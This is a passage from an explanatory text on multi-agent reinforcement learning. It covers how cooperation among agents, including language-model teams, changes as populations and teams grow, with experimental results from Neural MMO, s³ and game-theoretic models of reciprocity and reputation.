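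The fourth stage also needs a comparison with a teammate that doesn't cooperate, such as the hand-written foraging program. The tested agent may raise the team's average just by surviving longer, so the designer should measure how long the three strangers live. The agent has helped them if they live for 160 steps with the foraging program and 180 with the agent, but not if they live for 160 steps with either.

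## Testing in larger populations

A team that cooperates with strangers in a world of 128 agents may still break up in a world of 500. A population can grow in several ways, and each makes cooperation harder for a different reason. Starting from the 2021 setup of 32 teams of four, a designer could make these changes:

| Change | Example | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| More agents per team | 32 teams of eight | Learning from a shared reward and dividing the work |
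| More teams | 64 teams of four | Surviving among more rivals |
| More agents at test time than in training | Train with 128 agents, test with 256 | Acting well in conditions the policy has never met |

The designer also has to decide whether the extra agents in the last example join the existing teams or form new ones.

### Crowding in Neural MMO

Suarez and colleagues trained Neural MMO agents for one day each in populations of up to 4, 32 and 256. Agents could forage and gain skill levels, but they could not fight and had no teammates.

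| Population cap | Average lifetime in steps | Average distance travelled from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 89.26 | 7.66 |
| 32 | 144.14 | 11.41 |
| 256 | 227.36 | 15.44 |

Agents in the small populations foraged only around their starting points. In the largest population, competition for food pushed agents to search further away, and they learned to cover the whole map. When the researchers put agents from small populations into larger ones, the agents crowded together and starved. This weakness had not appeared in the small populations because fewer agents competed for the same food.

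The experiment shows that agents can learn to explore as a result of crowding, but it did not test cooperation. The researchers held training time constant, but not the amount of experience, so the shared network may have learned from more observations in the larger populations. They report their team experiment for only one population size, 128, so we don't know whether the pairs would have formed in a smaller or larger population.

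The number of agents is also a poor measure of crowding. Neural MMO's small maps hold 256 agents, with 64 tiles per agent, and its large maps hold 1,024 agents, with 1,024 tiles per agent. If agents spread out evenly, each would see about 3.5 others on a small map and 0.2 on a large one. On large maps, fighting agents trained on small maps lived for 73 steps, while those trained on large maps lived for 57. Training on large maps was unstable, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of population size. But it shows that agents can do well in a population four times as large as the one they trained in if they have enough room.

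### Language-model teams that grow after training

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) tested cooperation more directly in *s³*. They trained teams of four language-model agents, then evaluated the same models in teams of up to sixteen without further training.

All agents in a team are copies of one model. They have no leader, no assigned roles and no fixed order of turns. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and can't see its teammates' reasoning or results. It can send a message to one teammate or to all of them, and it decides when to read the messages it receives. Agents get random names in every game, which stops them from learning habits tied to a particular teammate. Their instructions suggest useful kinds of messages.

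The experiments used two tasks. In the number task, each agent receives a private number from 1 to 99, and at least one agent must submit the complete list in ascending order, which no agent can do alone. In the maze task, agents search 391 rooms for an exit hidden in one of 27 dead ends. Any agent can find the exit by itself, but a full search takes up to 780 moves, usually more than an agent can make within its limit of 8,192 tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces. Agents can divide the search by sending each other messages.

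Every member of a team receives the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used).

S is 1 if at least one agent succeeds and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half its token allowance receives 0.875. A failed team receives 0 however few tokens it used, so it gains nothing by giving up early.

The reward depends on the team's best result. Jha and colleagues rejected summing the results because larger teams would then earn more just for being larger. They expected that an average, which rewards each agent for being right itself, would lead agents to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus. Under an average, a team of four with one correct list in the number task would receive only a quarter of the reward for four correct lists, although the three extra correct lists add nothing.

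To turn this reward into a learning signal, the algorithm compares eight independent teams that attempt the same problem. Each team's advantage is

A = (team's reward − mean reward of the eight teams) / standard deviation.

Suppose two teams succeed and receive 0.9 each, while six fail and receive 0. The mean is 0.225 and the standard deviation about 0.39, so the successful teams have an advantage of about 1.7 and the failed teams about −0.6. The algorithm applies a team's advantage to every token that any of its members produced, including messages. This makes tokens from successful teams more probable and tokens from failed teams less probable.

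The method doesn't identify who contributed, so even an idle agent in a successful team gets full credit. Over many comparisons, behaviour that is more common in successful teams is reinforced, while the credit for behaviour that is equally common in successful and unsuccessful teams cancels out. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that this signal becomes noisier as teams grow, which agrees with the earlier noise calculation. They avoided much of the problem by training with only four agents.

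### When the shared reward mattered

The researchers trained several comparison groups. In one, agents could send messages but received a reward only for their own success. In another, the model imitated successful teams. For the maze, they also trained teams without messages, and single agents that they later ran in groups of four. With four agents, the success rates on new problems were:

| Training | Number task (per cent) | Maze task (per cent) |
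|---|---|---|
| Shared reward, with messages | 93.2 | 89.6 |
| Individual rewards, with messages | 12.5 | 90.6 |
| Imitation of successful teams | 34.9 | Not tested |
| Shared reward, no messages | Not tested | 70.3 |
| Agents trained alone | Not tested | 80.2 |

Before training, teams solved 1.6 per cent of the number problems. Early in training, about half of the teams included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, about 80 per cent of teams had settled on one broadcast from each agent. Most remaining failures were copying errors by an agent that had received every number.

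With individual rewards, an agent gained nothing by sending its number, because the number helped only its teammates. More and more agents read their messages before sending anything, and many never sent their number. Late in training, silent agents submitted a correct list 5.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent for agents that sent messages. Agents therefore had an incentive to free-ride, even though teams with a silent agent succeeded less often.

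Individual rewards worked just as well as shared reward in the maze. An agent that reads about an empty branch can save time and find the exit itself, so communication helps it earn its own reward. Shared reward therefore mattered only where helping others did not benefit the helper.

The maze results also depend heavily on demonstrations. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on games in which scripted explorers announced which branch they would search and reported empty branches. This training alone raised the team's success rate to 84.9 per cent, and reinforcement learning added only 4.7 percentage points. Without demonstrations, teams reached 13.5 per cent and did no better than agents trained alone. The number task provides better evidence that a shared reward can teach agents to coordinate, because it started without demonstrations, although its instructions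 included an example broadcast.

### From four agents to sixteen

The advantage of shared reward changed as the researchers added agents. The table shows its lead in percentage points:

| Agents | Number task: lead over imitation | Maze task: lead over agents trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.3 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 79.7 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 52.6 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 17.7 | −1.6 |
| 16 | Not given | 0.0 |

With eight agents, twice the number used in training, teams solved over 25 times as many number problems as the strongest baseline, a gap of 52.6 percentage points. These figures imply success rates of about 55 per cent for the teams and 2 per cent for the baseline. The ratio is so large because the baseline solved almost no problems. The trained teams kept much of their ability, but their success rate fell from 93 per cent. With sixteen agents, every method performed poorly.

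Jha and colleagues use a simple bound to explain why the number task gets harder. Suppose that each transfer of a number to an agent succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. An agent needs N − 1 transfers to have the full list, so it gets them all with probability qᴺ⁻¹. One complete list is enough, and adding up the chances of all N agents gives an upper limit:

P(success) ≤ min(1, N × qᴺ⁻¹).

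For q = 0.9, the product is 4 × 0.729 = 2.92 with four agents and 16 × 0.206 = 3.29 with sixteen. Neither value constrains the probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway. The product drops below 1 only with 35 or more agents. The chance that one particular agent receives everything is more informative, since it falls from 73 per cent with four agents to 21 per cent with sixteen. To keep it at 73 per cent with sixteen agents, each transfer would have to succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

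A team's actual chance of success depends on how its agents' errors are related. Suppose that agents always read their messages correctly but each independently fails to broadcast with probability 0.1. The team can still succeed if one agent fails to broadcast, because that agent has its own number and receives all the others. If two or more fail, no agent has the full list. The success rate is 95 per cent with four agents and 51 per cent with sixteen.

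In the maze, extra agents help even if they never communicate. If each agent finds the exit in a third of games, independently of the others, at least one of four succeeds in 80 per cent of games and at least one of eight in 96 per cent. With eight agents, communication had little left to improve, so its lead disappeared. The 9.4-point lead with four agents was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the lead with six was. Designers should always compare a large team with the same number of independent agents, because comparing it with a single agent would make gains from extra attempts look like gains from cooperation.

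These experiments used two constructed tasks and small models (0.6 billion parameters for the number task and 1.7 billion for the maze). The researchers trained each version only once and repeated only the evaluation, so another training run might give different results. The study tested larger teams but included no rival teams. All teammates were copies of the same model, so it did not test cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

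Much larger groups of language-model agents can also work together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents did so unprompted during an evaluation, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) puts the number of agents at around 1,200. This finding does not show which training incentive was responsible.

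### Growing the population in stages

Training agents in a large population from the start exposes them to the noisiest learning signal before they have learned anything. *Evolutionary Population Curriculum for Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead starts training in a small population and adds agents in stages. Agents that excel in a small group may not do so in a larger one, so evolutionary selection at each stage favours those that adapt best. The paper reports better performance and more stable training than its baselines.

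Starting with a small population can also save computation. If the population starts at 4 agents and doubles after each stage until it reaches 128, with all six stages equally long, the simulation handles about a third as many agent steps as it would with 128 agents throughout. However, selection needs several candidate groups, and training three at every stage would cancel almost the entire saving.

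Growing the population in stages gives less control over what agents learn, because habits from the early stages can persist. In Neural MMO, agents in a population of four learned to stay near their starting points, which is the wrong habit for a crowded map. A smaller map in the early stages would keep the amount of food per agent similar. Agents trained in populations of up to 128 have also never experienced a population of 256, so their training results don't show how they would behave in one.

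### Replacing neighbours with their average

Learning a separate response to every combination of neighbours' actions soon becomes impossible. *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaces the neighbours with one virtual agent that represents their average action. Each agent learns a value

Q(s, a, ā),

where s is the state, a is the agent's own action and ā is the average action of its neighbours. With five actions, ā consists of just five proportions, whether the agent has ten neighbours or a hundred.

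The average of the neighbours' actions doesn't show which neighbour took which action. Suppose two of agent A's four neighbours are attacking. The average is the same whether they are two enemies attacking A or A's teammate B and an enemy fighting each other. A should probably run away in the first case and help B in the second, but it can't tell the cases apart unless the state includes who is attacking whom.

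Averages can also hide pairs, because two populations can have the same average action even if agents act in pairs in only one of them. For example, if every agent attacks half the time, partners who always act together both attack in 50 per cent of steps, while two agents who decide independently both attack in only 25 per cent. *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) notes that an exact analysis would have to track such local correlations, which is generally intractable in large populations. A designer therefore can't use a method that tracks only the average action to find out whether teams split into pairs.

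The approximation has other limitations. *Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes agents are homogeneous and indistinguishable, which poorly describes teammates and enemies. According to *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025), agents respond to the average action from the previous step, so they may react late. The original method also assumes each agent has global information. *Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* (2023) adapts it to limited vision by learning which neighbours matter most and ignoring the rest.

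In mean-field games, each agent responds to the distribution of the whole population. Wu, Lauriere and colleagues (2025) point out in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* that most work in this area finds an equilibrium for only one sequence of population distributions. Their policies receive the current distribution as an input, so they can adapt to different starting conditions. A Neural MMO agent sees only a 15 by 15 square, so it would have to estimate the distribution from that.

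The theory relies on each agent's influence shrinking as the population grows. This is reasonable for one outsider among a thousand, but adding more teams doesn't reduce a teammate's influence on a team of four. For Neural MMO, it would make more sense to average the outsiders and track each teammate separately.

### Learners in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies how selfish learners behave in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An agent's strategy consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one for after its partner cooperated and one for after its partner defected. Each agent plays against the whole population and adjusts both probabilities in the direction that most increases its own average payoff.

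An agent can gain by cooperating if its partner is more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Suppose each act of cooperation reduces the agent's reward by c, and each time the partner cooperates, the agent's reward increases by b. The agent then gains overall when the difference between the partner's probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection is greater than c/b.

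In the main simulation, 2,500 agents that all learned at the same rate ended up always defecting. When their learning rates varied, they learned to return cooperation almost every time and to forgive about half of all defections. This happened because, although forgiveness collapsed early in both cases, some slow learners kept returning cooperation long enough to make it worthwhile for others.

Wolfe and Plotkin then compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 while varying the payoffs and the spread of learning rates. With 10 agents, runs with the same settings often ended differently, some in cooperation and others in defection. With 1,000, they almost always ended the same way, though whether the agents cooperated depended on the payoffs and learning rates. A designer who tests a small population therefore needs more runs to find out what usually happens.

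Adding a little random noise to the learning process also led a population with equal learning rates to cooperate, although two noisy learners on their own still defected. Neural MMO's baseline agents share one network and one learning rate, but their training is noisy, so the theory does not clearly predict whether they will cooperate.

Group size can matter even if population size does not. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen et al., 2026) analyses a game in which k agents can each contribute c to a common pool. The game multiplies the contributions by r_A while the environment is in good condition, or by a smaller number, r_B, after it has degraded, and divides the result equally. Each agent that doesn't contribute adds 1/k to the risk of degradation, and recovery requires everyone to contribute.

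If the others contribute, an agent that stops saves c. It loses its share of its own contribution, r_A c/k, and the higher risk of degradation costs it another γ(r_A − r_B)c/k on average, where γ is the discount factor. Contributing therefore pays if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B).

For this to make cooperation stable, γ(r_A − r_B) must also be at least 1. With r_A = 3, r_B = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit on group size is 4.35, so cooperation is stable in groups of four but not in groups of five. The formula doesn't include the size of the whole population, so adding more groups of four would leave the incentive unchanged.

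### Reputation among strangers

Reciprocity becomes less useful when agents rarely meet the same partner again. If meetings are random, an agent has a 1 in 9 chance of meeting the same partner twice in a row in a population of 10, and a 1 in 999 chance in a population of 1,000. Agents can still reward cooperation if they can see how a stranger has treated others.

In one of the models by Geng and colleagues, an agent has a good reputation after cooperating and a bad one after defecting. Agents see a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assume it is good. They always defect against partners they know to be bad and learn whether to cooperate with the rest. Cooperation with good partners is stable when

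γq > c/b.

If b is twice c and γ is 0.9, agents must see reputations more than 56 per cent of the time, but the threshold falls to 22 per cent if b is five times c. Population size doesn't appear in this condition either, but keeping q high may be harder in a large world where few agents witness any one action.

*Emergence of cooperation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reputation differently. It placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four nearest neighbours. Cooperation raised an agent's reputation and defection lowered it. Each agent gave more weight to its neighbours' average payoff, and less to its own, when their reputations were better. All agents could learn to cooperate when the extra gain from defecting was at most 0.42. Above that, cooperation collapsed abruptly. At 0.47, some runs ended in almost complete defection and others with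 about 80 per cent of agents cooperating.

In Zhao and colleagues' work, reputation changes the reward from which agents learn, much as a higher team spirit would, although they describe it as information that shapes learning without changing the game's payoffs. Their result therefore shows what happens when good reputations lead agents to share reward, not that reputation alone makes selfish agents cooperate. Because the collapse is abrupt, a slightly greater temptation could reverse the result, so testing only one setting could be misleading.

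All of these games are much simpler than Neural MMO. Agents don't move, look for food or die, and in most of the games they only choose between cooperating and defecting. In Zhao and colleagues' model, each agent learns a table of just 12 values. The models help explain why cooperation might survive in a large population, but they can't predict how large a Neural MMO population could grow before its teams broke up.

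### Testing growth in Neural MMO

To test whether agents cope with a larger population, a designer can compare agents trained and tested with 128 agents, agents trained with 128 and tested with 256, and agents trained and tested with 256. If only the agents trained with 128 do badly when tested with 256, they have failed to adapt to the larger population. If both groups tested with 256 do badly, either the larger world is harder to survive in or the agents trained there have not learned enough.

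The designer should run this comparison with 64 teams of four and again with 32 teams of eight. Counting the teammates that join each fight would show whether the teams of eight stay together, divide into fours or still split into pairs.

If the number of agents doubles, keeping the space per agent constant requires a map with twice the area, or about 181 by 181 tiles instead of 128 by 128. Agents start at the edge of the map, which grows by only 41 per cent, so each agent has 29 per cent less edge and the start is more crowded. Recording deaths in the first steps separately would distinguish the effects of this crowding from a failure of cooperation.
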